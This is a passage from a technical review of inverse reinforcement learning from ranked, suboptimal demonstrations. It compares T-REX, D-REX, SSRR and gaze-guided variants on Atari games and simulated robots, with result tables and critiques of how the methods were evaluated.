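The left side is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the demonstrations. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the agent's play and optimal play on any feature the reward uses, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 200 times that error, so an error of 0.01 requires a gap of at least 2.

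The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator plays badly, because that leaves more room for improvement. It is also very strict, since one badly misjudged screen can make it fail even if the agent never reaches that screen. Checking it requires knowing the true reward. An agent may well surpass its demonstrators even when the condition fails.

### When the ranking misleads

The Space Invaders example worked because the middle player hit more aliens with fewer shots. Suppose instead that the three players had fired 10, 20 and 40 shots, two for every alien they hit. A reward for shots alone would then fit the ranking as well as a reward for hitting aliens. An agent trained on the reward for shots might hold down the fire button and hit very little. Shots would then no longer predict success, even though the original ranking was correct.

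*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found failures of this general kind in simulated tasks, where misidentified rewards led to poor play. Extrapolation therefore requires both an accurate ranking and features that still separate good play from bad when the play is better than any of the demonstrations.

In Breakout, a feature that tracks progress can stop doing so partway through the game. Brown and colleagues found that the screen with the highest learned reward had many bricks missing, while the screen with the lowest had a complete wall. Missing bricks are a sensible measure of progress until the player clears the wall and a new one appears. At that point she has played better than anyone in the demonstrations, but her screen looks like the start of a game, so the learned reward would probably drop. The T-REX agent averaged 221 points,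 about half of what the first wall is worth, so its average score is little evidence of how the learned reward handles a new wall.

In Space Invaders, by contrast, the network gave the highest reward to a screen with no aliens left and the player's barriers intact. None of the demonstrations contained a screen without aliens, so the network had correctly extended the pattern "fewer aliens is better" beyond them.

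*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the related objection that T-REX fixes its reward function before training the agent. When the agent reaches a screen unlike any in the demonstrations, the learned reward may be wrong, and later training doesn't correct it. This risk grows as the agent improves and reaches more such screens.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that a reward fitted to a ranking of demonstrators, as in T-REX, can be wrong even when the demonstrations are nearly optimal. They construct datasets in which the demonstrators, taken together, are arbitrarily close to optimal, yet the fitted reward still rates the optimal policy below another by a fixed amount. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in real recordings. Kim and colleagues also note that the earlier theory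 guaranteed improvement on the demonstrator, not recovery of the right reward. A ranking also doesn't help when two demonstrators are equally good at different things.

### Results with partly trained agents

For the main Atari test, Brown and colleagues used demonstrations by PPO agents trained on the true score. They recorded one full game from each of 12 copies of an agent, saved during training and usually 50 updates apart. For Seaquest, they used copies only five updates apart because the agent improved so quickly. As with the walking robots, the demonstrators' goal is known because they were trained on a known reward.

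The table compares T-REX with two methods that imitate the demonstrator. BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) works out the likely actions from the screens and copies them. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a player against a discriminator, much as Tucker and colleagues did.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
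| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four, although its learned reward matched the game score poorly in Q\*bert and Pong. The imitation methods usually scored below even the average demonstration. GAIL did badly even though the team gave it the actions and ten games from the best copy of the agent.

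In several games, the best demonstration sets a low standard. Zhang and colleagues' amateurs averaged about 440 in Breakout, twice the T-REX agent's score, and Hester's expert reached 101,120 in Seaquest. In Pong, where the score is points won minus points lost, the T-REX agent still lost on average. Each T-REX figure is also the best of three training runs as measured by the hidden score, and someone without access to that score couldn't choose the best run this way.

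The comparison with BCO and GAIL doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from T-REX's algorithm and how much from the ranking, which neither of the other methods uses. The team tried giving BCO only the better demonstrations, but this didn't help, probably because so little data remained.

A closer rival is a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which starts from demonstrations and then collects comparisons while the agent trains. It used far better demonstrations than T-REX and 3,400 comparisons, while T-REX used at most 66. T-REX still scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, three of the seven games tested with both methods. It scored lower in the other four, with the largest gap in Hero, where the 2018 method averaged 35,000.

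In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, killing creatures and rescuing trapped miners. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of zero to the game's complexity and to poor extrapolation. Crowley and colleagues add that the parts of a long game are hard to compare. A clip of someone blowing up a wall and a clip of someone approaching a miner show different tasks, and the overall ranking of the two games doesn't help much in deciding which clip is better. Crowley and colleagues' method therefore compares whole games, using only some of the frames to save computing time, as Brown and colleagues had done for Enduro. They tested it on capture the flag but not on Hero, so it is unknown whether it would solve Hero.

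### Rankings by crowdworkers

A ranking by score is free of errors, but people who rank demonstrations by eye will make some. Brown and colleagues first tested the effect of errors on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by starting with the correct ranking and swapping adjacent demonstrations. T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the Atari demonstrations. Each worker read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side, and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". They collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure", which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs.

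| Game | Pairs used | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking | T-REX, ranking by score | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 253 | 221 | 32 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 587 | 84 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 | 13,235 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −13 | −2 | −6 |
| Q\*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 | 800 |
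| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 655 | 747 | 600 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 1,005 | 1,033 | 600 |

The main text of the T-REX paper gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, but its appendix lists Enduro at 58.6%, or 34 correct pairs out of 58. Guessing would get about 29 right. The team regards these workers as a worst case because they hadn't played the games and some may have clicked at random.

With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders, it did about as well as with the correct ranking. The Q\*bert score doubled. A less accurate ranking should not help, so scores probably vary a good deal between training runs. Pong got much worse, even though the workers ordered about four in five pairs correctly.

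The workers were almost as unreliable in Beam Rider as in Enduro, with 20 wrong pairs against 24, but the Beam Rider agent lost no performance and the Enduro agent failed completely, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern. The rule about when clips start may be one reason. Even when workers put two Beam Rider games in the wrong order, the clip labelled "better" never starts earlier than the other, so the pair can still teach the network to reward progress. Enduro's training used whole games, so the rule didn't apply. Enduro's lower accuracy and fewer training pairs may also have contributed.

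If this explanation is right, some of the tolerance for bad rankings comes from the order of events within each game rather than from the workers' judgements. Training on a completely shuffled ranking of the Atari games would show how much of it does. Brown and colleagues added artificial errors only to the ranking for Hopper, where they drew the clips at random.

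## What score-ranked learning achieved with human play

T-REX's main Atari tests used partly trained agents as demonstrators. The agents' goal was known for certain, but their mistakes may not resemble a person's. Brown and colleagues also tried the method on human recordings of the five games in Kurin and colleagues' volunteer collection.

### Twelve novice games per title

The team removed games with duplicate final scores and sorted the rest by score. It then selected 12 games per title, without explaining how. It described the players as novices. The team gave T-REX the ranking and ran it with its usual settings. Each T-REX figure below is an average over 30 games from the best of three training runs.

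| Game | Best of the 12 human games | Average of the 12 | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,360 | 818 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864 | 20,000 |

In three of the five titles, T-REX outscored the best of the 12 human games it had learned from, with about twice the score in Space Invaders, five times in Video Pinball and eight times in Q\*bert. In the other two, it scored below the average of the human games. Comparing T-REX's average with the best human game is a strict test, but that average comes from T-REX's best training run, which again favours T-REX.

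Removing recordings with duplicate scores gives a ranking without ties, but it also makes the 12 games less typical. Points in Montezuma's Revenge come in hundreds, so many of the 668 recordings must share the same few low totals. Keeping one recording per total gives the rarer, higher scores more weight, so the average of 1,275 is probably well above what most beginners earned.

### How much the three wins are worth

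"Best human" here means the best of the 12 selected games. Other volunteers on the same website did far better, reaching 41,425 points in Q\*bert, 3,355 in Space Invaders and 67,150 in Video Pinball. A fairer sense of scale comes from placing T-REX between random play and the best recording in the whole dataset:

$$\frac{\text{T-REX}-\text{random}}{\text{dataset best}-\text{random}}$$

This is 0 for an agent no better than random play and 1 for an agent whose average score equals that of the best volunteer game. The random-play scores in the table are Kurin and colleagues' own. They also quote the scores for DQN, which learned from the true score.

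| Game | Random play | T-REX | DQN | Dataset best | T-REX's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 162 | 6,869 | 10,596 | 41,425 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 156 | 1,092 | 1,976 | 3,355 | 0.29 |
| Video Pinball | 30,368 | 20,000 | 42,684 | 67,150 | −0.28 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 211 | 551 | 2,311 | 29,311 | 0.01 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27,900 | 0 |

The dataset best is a demanding standard because it is the highest-scoring of several hundred games. T-REX still covered 16% of the distance in Q\*bert, while the best game it learned from covered less than 2%.

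Q\*bert is also where T-REX compares best with copying. Kurin and colleagues' cloned agent averaged 545 points there after training on the top 5% of recordings. They quote 5,134 for an agent that imitated Hester's expert, whose games scored between 80,700 and 99,450. T-REX scored higher than both agents using a dozen games that never exceeded 875 points. However, it had the large advantage of 50 million frames of practice in the game, while the agents in Kurin and colleagues' experiment learned from recordings alone.

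The Video Pinball result is much weaker, because T-REX averaged only 20,000 points and random play averaged 30,368. The random-play average has a standard error of 3,724 over 100 games, so single games have a standard deviation of about 37,000. If T-REX's games vary as much, its 30-game average has a standard error of about 6,800, and the gap between the two averages is only 1.3 times their combined standard error. T-REX may therefore not be worse than random play, but there is no evidence that it is better.

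The 12 human pinball games did even worse, with the best earning about a seventh of the random-play average. People are unlikely to be that much worse at pinball than a program that presses buttons at random. It is more likely that many of them quit early, while the program always played to the end.

Random scores also depend on the test procedure. Kurin and colleagues' agents could choose a new action at every frame, while T-REX's agents held each action for four. *Turning Sand to Gold*, a 2025 reinforcement learning paper, reprints random scores from an earlier source. It lists 164 for Q\*bert, almost the same as Kurin and colleagues' 162, but 307 for Ms. Pac-Man, where they found 211. Differences of this size are too small to overturn T-REX's wins in Q\*bert, where it scored about 42 times the random score, and Space Invaders, where it scored about 7 times.

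### The maze games

Brown and colleagues attribute the failures on Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge to the kind of game. Both require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. They note that Hero, where T-REX had scored zero with agent demonstrations, makes similar demands.

This is plausible for Ms. Pac-Man. A ghost beside the player is usually a threat, but it is an opportunity just after she has eaten a power pill, so it has to lower the learned reward in the first case and raise it in the second. A dozen ranked games may not contain enough examples of both.

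However, DQN also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, although it trained on the true score, so the zero doesn't show that the learned reward was wrong. An agent that moves at random almost never reaches the first key, so it gets no points to learn from.

An experiment by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, supports this explanation. They trained agents on a reward inferred from thousands of comparisons between short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons. Without human demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or in Private Eye, a detective game that also requires long exploration. Agents that started with demonstrations reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. T-REX uses human play only to learn the reward, and its agent starts untrained.

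A good learned reward could have helped the agent explore by rising steadily as the character approached the key. T-REX's reward evidently didn't do this well enough. But a researcher who saw only the final score could not tell whether the reward was poor or the agent had failed to exploit a sound one.

Exploration is easier in Ms. Pac-Man, where dots are everywhere and an agent earns points from the first second. DQN averaged 2,311 there, about four times as much as T-REX. T-REX's lower score is therefore more likely due to its learned reward than to poor exploration.

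### Ranking by skill or by length

Longer games offer more chances to score. Players in Kurin and colleagues' collection could leave whenever they liked, and the recordings are short, averaging about 40 seconds in Q\*bert and two minutes in Video Pinball. Ranking the recordings by final score may therefore partly rank them by length, placing quick scorers who left early below slower players who stayed.

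T-REX compares clips of equal length rather than whole games, but game length still affects training because the clip from the better game can't start earlier than the clip from the worse game. Ignoring the length of the clips themselves, the better clip starts about 250 observations later on average if both games last 1,000 observations, and about 1,750 later if the better game lasts 4,000 and the worse one 1,000. As the better games get longer, the network can succeed more by rewarding screens that look as if they come from late in a game.

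There is a precedent in Pong, where the demonstrators were agents. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX overfit the poor demonstrations and learned to reward longer games that had no clear win or loss.

A reward for reaching late screens can still produce a good score, so the confound is a bigger problem for the claim that T-REX inferred what the players wanted than for the scores. It could explain almost all of the Video Pinball result, since merely finishing the game beats players who left before the end. It explains less of the Q\*bert result, because random play there also continues until the game ends and earns only 162 points.

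Researchers could test this with the existing data by dropping the abandoned games and running T-REX again, or by ranking the games by length instead of score. If the agents did just as well, the score ranking would have added little. Brown and colleagues report neither test, and they don't mention excluding abandoned games from their 12.

### Adding eye movements

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran T-REX on a different set of human recordings, Atari-HEAD by Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. They used 15-minute trials, which removes most of the length confound. Some may remain because the game waited for the player, so someone who paused often would have recorded fewer frames.

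Saran and colleagues were mainly interested in the eye tracking. On a crowded screen, a good game and a bad one differ in many ways, and a network with little data can learn from the wrong differences. Where a player looked is a clue to what mattered for her decision, so they added a penalty to T-REX's training when the network ignores the parts of the screen that people look at.

They first used real eye movements to train a network that predicts where a person would look. For each screen this gives a heat map $g$, whose values sum to 1. They then took a map $f$ of how strongly each region of the screen activates the reward network, also scaled to sum to 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty is

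$$\text{CGL}=\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\ln\frac{g_{ij}}{f_{ij}}$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the rows and columns of the map. CGL stands for coverage-based gaze loss. The full training loss is $(1-\alpha)$ times T-REX's ranking loss plus $\alpha$ times this penalty.

Suppose a Breakout screen has only two regions, and the player's gaze is 80% on the ball and 20% on the paddle. A reward network with the same split has no penalty. One with 10% on the ball and 90% on the paddle has a penalty of $0.8\ln 8+0.2\ln 0.22$, or about 1.36. The gaze term doesn't indicate whether the ball's position is good or bad, so the network has to learn that from the ranking.

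The penalty formula does indirectly punish a network for attending to places the player ignored, although Saran and colleagues say it doesn't. Because the values of $f$ sum to 1, any attention elsewhere leaves less for the ball, and the penalty reaches zero only when the two maps match exactly.

Tests on 20 games used either 30 minutes of play (two trials, the fewest that T-REX can compare) or about 300 minutes. With each amount, the gaze penalty improved T-REX's score in 15 games. The average improvement was 390% with 30 minutes and 374% with 300.

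These averages overstate the typical benefit. The largest gain with 30 minutes of data was 3,567%, in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37, both below the 65 that *Turning Sand to Gold* lists for random play. Without that game the average improvement falls to about 177%, and the median is about 71%. The average also leaves out four games in which plain T-REX scored zero and the gaze version didn't, because a percentage gain from zero is undefined.

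Tuning may have favoured the gaze version too. Saran and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$, a setting that plain T-REX doesn't have. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot by chance, so the best of nine attempts tends to beat a single one even if gaze contributes nothing. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as Breakout's rise from 53 to 438 points, because Breakout improved about as much with the smaller amount of data.

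The next table gives the 300-minute results for eight of the games, next to behavioural cloning with and without the same gaze penalty.

| Game | T-REX | T-REX with gaze | Cloning | Cloning with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 53 | 438 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Demon Attack | 463 | 17,589 | 848 | 1,375 |
| Space Invaders | 411 | 1,564 | 244 | 364 |
| Seaquest | 0 | 729 | 176 | 611 |
| Alien | 360 | 1,007 | 694 | 2,027 |
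| Ms. Pac-Man | 314 | 527 | 1,200 | 1,590 |
| Hero | 0 | 2.5 | 9,520 | 16,937 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 490 | 1,720 |

T-REX with gaze did best in games about shooting or hitting things, while cloning did best in games that require navigation. T-REX still did poorly in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge when gaze was added. The cloned agents show that a network can learn useful play from these recordings. Copying a player's actions takes an agent to the first key without any exploration, which fits the explanation that T-REX failed because its agent never found the key.

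Saran and colleagues also examined which parts of the screen most affected the reward network. In Breakout, the gaze version had learned to attend to the ball, as people do, but plain T-REX had not. In a Ms. Pac-Man example, the player attended to two places at once, but the network did not attend to both.

Gaze may not be essential for this kind of help. In tests with BCO, a version of cloning that learns only from the screens, the team replaced the gaze maps with maps of what was moving. With 300 minutes of data, gaze maps improved scores by 344% on average and motion maps by 213%. But most of that difference comes from one game, Centipede. Without it, the averages are about 101% for gaze and 108% for motion. The team didn't try motion maps with T-REX, so T-REX's gains from gaze could also come from directing the network to moving objects.

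### More skilled demonstrators

The Atari-HEAD players were much better than the 12 novices. T-REX did not surpass the Atari-HEAD players in any of the games for which Zhang and colleagues' averages appear above. In Ms. Pac-Man the players averaged 28,031 points in their 15-minute trials, and T-REX never reached 1,000 with or without gaze. In Enduro they averaged 336, and T-REX scored less than one point. T-REX came closest in Breakout, where with gaze it almost exactly matched the players' average of about 440.

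The same difficulty appears with the method of Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents started by imitating the recordings of Hester's expert. In their comparison with T-REX, Brown and colleagues say this method took 3,400 comparisons. But the scores they quote come from runs with 6,800, plus extra pairs in which the expert's clips were automatically rated above the agent's early play. The last column is for agents that started from the same expert games and trained on the true score.

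| Game | Expert's worst game | Expert's best game | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 12,594 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 17 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 383 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,155 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −12 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
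| Q\*bert | 80,700 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 56,510 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents with a learned reward beat the expert's best score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues count only Enduro and Pong as superhuman, which is reasonable because the margin in Breakout was small and scores in that game varied a lot between runs. In the other six games, the agents' average score was no higher than the expert's worst.

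Brown and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to the imitation part of the method, which favours the expert's actions over alternatives. But an agent that copied the expert perfectly would score as well as the expert, and these agents scored far worse. In five of the six games, agents trained on the true score also fell below the expert's worst game, so a perfect learned reward would probably not have been enough in those games, at least with this training method. Hero was the only game in which the true score produced an agent better than the expert and the learned reward did not.

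Comparisons, like rankings, can fail to convey how much better one behavior is than another. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the comparisons in Seaquest didn't convey how much more the player earns by collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. Their agents also never learned to surface, partly because the team had removed the signal that a game was over.

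Brown and colleagues calculate that the demonstrations Ibarz and colleagues used were on average 38 times better than those used for T-REX, so "better than the demonstrator" means different things for the two methods. In Seaquest, T-REX beat its best demonstration but earned less than 1% of the expert's best score.

### Little follow-up on human recordings

Researchers still use these datasets, but few recent studies infer rewards from them. Most of the work on Atari-HEAD from 2025 and 2026 concerns imitation or attention. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) trains agents to imitate a single player in Freeway, Seaquest and Asterix. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) predicts a player's next action from the screen and the player's gaze. Its processed data include the game's rewards, but its models train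 only on the actions. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what people and trained agents attend to in six games. *GABRIL* also uses gaze to train a policy, without inferring a reward.

In Minecraft, the nearest example is KAIROS, an IRL entry to the BASALT competition. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* used it as a baseline in 2026 and reported that on multi-step tasks, such as making a waterfall, KAIROS drifted into situations unlike those in its training data. BASALT's tasks have no score, so results like this can't show whether KAIROS inferred the right reward.

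## Learning when the ranking is not given by the score

When researchers rank demonstrations by their true score, T-REX learns its reward partly from the same score that is later used to evaluate the agent. To use the score only for evaluation, they need another way to rank the demonstrations. They have tried adding random noise, using the order in which a learner made its attempts, and comparing demonstrators with each other.

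### Ranking by noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum start from the fact that it is easy to make play worse. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), takes unranked demonstrations and generates ranked ones from them. On Atari it has five steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Make the copy clumsy. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice otherwise. The levels are 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
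3. Record 20 games at each level, or 100 in all.
4. Rank every game above all the games with more noise. Games at the same level tie.
5. Give this ranking to T-REX, which fits a reward function with its usual Bradley–Terry loss, and train a new agent on that reward.

Suppose the copy plays three games of Breakout. It returns the ball 12 times with 2% noise, five times with 50% and once with 100%. D-REX ranks the games by noise level alone, which gives three pairs: 2% beats 50%, 2% beats 100%, and 50% beats 100%. Returning the ball is more common in the higher-ranked game of every pair, so it gains reward. The side walls gain none because they look the same in all three games.

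Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions as well as the screens, so the delay between screen and key press in full-speed human recordings affects it.

### When more noise means worse play

D-REX assumes that the copy plays clearly better than random. Brown, Goo and Niekum analyse a simplified game with one best action on every screen. If the copy chooses that action with probability $\beta$ and there are $|A|$ possible actions, the chance of a mistake at noise level $\epsilon$ is

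$$p_\epsilon=(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

This rises with $\epsilon$ only if $\beta>1/|A|$, that is, if the copy picks the best action more often than random choice would. The next table applies the formula to an invented game with six actions and 1,000 decisions.

| Noise | Expected mistakes, good copy ($\beta=0.6$) | Expected mistakes, near-random copy ($\beta=0.18$) |
|---|---|---|
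| 2% | 409 | 820 |
| 25% | 508 | 823 |
| 50% | 617 | 827 |
| 75% | 725 | 830 |
| 100% | 833 | 833 |

With the good copy, neighbouring noise levels differ by about 100 mistakes, while the count in a single game varies by chance by only about 15, so the ranking is almost always right. With the near-random copy, noise barely worsens play because there is little skill to lose. Neighbouring levels differ by about three mistakes and the count varies by chance by about 12, so a pair of games from neighbouring levels is in the right order only about 58% of the time.

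If the copy is worse than chance, noise improves its play and the ranking is reversed. This can happen when a copy gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball, and a copy that never presses it will wait forever unless random presses restart the game. Brown, Goo and Niekum ran into this problem, so their lowest noise level on Atari is above zero.

The formula counts mistakes and treats each decision separately, but in a real game one mistake can lead to others. For that case the team proves only an upper limit on how much worse play can get. The limit rises with noise, but that doesn't guarantee that play actually gets worse. Experiments provide better evidence. In seven Atari games, the copies' average scores fell almost steadily as noise increased, until they reached the level of random play.

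### Atari results with agent demonstrators

Partly trained agents played all the demonstration games in these tests, ten per title. The team chose agents that scored well above random play and well below a fully trained agent, which made it likely that D-REX's assumption would hold. The D-REX scores are averages over 20 games from the best of three training runs. The last column is for an agent whose only reward was one point for every time step it stayed in the game.

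| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Copy | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

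D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong, without rankings from a person or the score. Brown, Goo and Niekum report an average improvement of 39% over the best demonstration, excluding Q\*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. That average includes a 168% fall in Pong, a percentage that means little because Pong scores can be negative. Also excluding Pong, the average is 81%, more than half of which comes from Beam Rider.

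The survival agent also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, although its reward did not use the demonstrations. D-REX's wins in these three games, half of its six, are therefore weak evidence that it inferred a goal. Its wins in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the survival agent scored almost no points in them.

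However, D-REX had extra help with this problem. The team added four recordings in which nobody pressed anything and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, some agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. Brown, Goo and Niekum acknowledge that adding them puts some knowledge of the games into the reward. The survival agent had no such penalty for idleness, so the comparison doesn't show how much of D-REX's advantage in these two games came from the noise ranking.

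D-REX scored higher than T-REX in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders and lower in the other four games, so losing the true ranking evidently did not ruin the results. The comparison is only rough, because D-REX had better demonstrators in all seven games.

### People are harder to copy

The copies in the table play about as well as the agents they learned from. Those agents are partly trained neural networks, each with one consistent way of playing that another network can imitate from ten games. Copies of human players have been much weaker. The agent cloned from volunteers' Space Invaders games did no better than random play, so adding noise to it would produce a nearly meaningless ranking. In Breakout, the clone of the Atari-HEAD players hardly scored.

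Ms. Pac-Man looks more promising. The clone trained on Atari-HEAD scored well above the random baseline in that game, so adding more noise could probably make its play steadily worse. But all the ranked games would then be far worse than the players' own, and the learned reward would have to extrapolate across that gap. A researcher could put the human recordings at the top of the ranking, but the network might then learn to recognise human habits rather than good play.

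Random noise also differs from the mistakes people make. The newcomer, for example, flees from every ghost because she doesn't know about power pills. Her copy flees too, and a noisier copy flees less reliably, so the noise ranking makes fleeing look desirable even when the ghosts are edible. Ranking several players by score could correct this, because the better players would have eaten ghosts.

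Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, object to degrading play with noise because the damage depends on whether the noise occurs at a critical moment, and because noisy play covers only some of the ways to play badly. They degrade play systematically instead, and report that their learned reward matches the true one at least as well as an existing method's does.

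Ranking by noise is fairer to players with unusual goals than ranking by score. If someone plays Montezuma's Revenge to explore the maze, adding noise to a policy cloned from her play will make it explore less, so D-REX could learn a reward for exploring. That reward might be closer to what she wanted than one learned from her score, though an agent trained on it might score lower in the game.

### Fitting a curve to the noise

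D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) argues that this discards useful information. Its example has three games with different amounts of noise. If the learned returns of the cleanest and noisiest games are held fixed, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle game's return is exactly halfway between them. This is true whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, although a game with 1% noise should be nearly as good as one with none.

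The theorem somewhat overstates the problem because it assumes the method can set the middle return freely. But the network assigns rewards to screens, and a game with 1% noise contains much the same screens as a clean one, so their returns would probably be close even under D-REX's loss.

Self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) replaces the ranking with a curve. It first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward function and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, measures the noisy play with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

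$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of noise, and $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, steepness and position. Finally, SSRR trains a new reward function so that the total reward of each noisy game is as close as possible to the curve's value. If $c=100$, $k=-10$, $x_0=0.5$ and $y_0=0$, the targets for games with 0%, 25% and 100% noise are about 99, 92 and 1. The halfway rule would give the game with 25% noise a return of 50.

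To check the shape of the curve, the team added noise to fully trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The S-curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption. The robot tasks had 20 noise levels, but each Atari game had only five. The Atari evidence is therefore weak, because a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth decline through five points.

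The main test used three simulated robots, with partly trained agents as demonstrators. The figures are true returns.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's returns were on average almost three times the demonstrators' and nearly 90% above D-REX's. For both methods, the team trained five reward functions and kept the one that correlated best with the hidden true reward, so that reward still influenced the result.

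Chen, Paleja and Gombolay did not train any Atari agents with SSRR. Its first step, adversarial IRL, would be an obstacle because it had barely worked on those games. Crowley and colleagues make the same objection and add that choosing the shape of the curve in advance may bias the learned returns.

The only human data in the SSRR study are five table-tennis strokes, which the researchers demonstrated by moving a robot's arm. They deliberately made the strokes mediocre, so they knew the goal was more speed and topspin. The robot's successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations. The paper also claims 40% more topspin, but the downward acceleration it used as a measure rose by 14%. That measure includes gravity, so the 40% figure may come from subtracting gravity. With either figure, the robot outperformed its human demonstrator, but only on a single stroke, which requires no planning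 over a long game.

### Ranking by order of practice

Someone who is learning a task usually gets better at it, so later attempts can be ranked above earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tried this with T-REX on the same three types of simulated robot. They took recordings of an agent from regular points in its training and ranked them by date instead of by return. The table gives the distance travelled, with separate rows for recordings from earlier and later in training.

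| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

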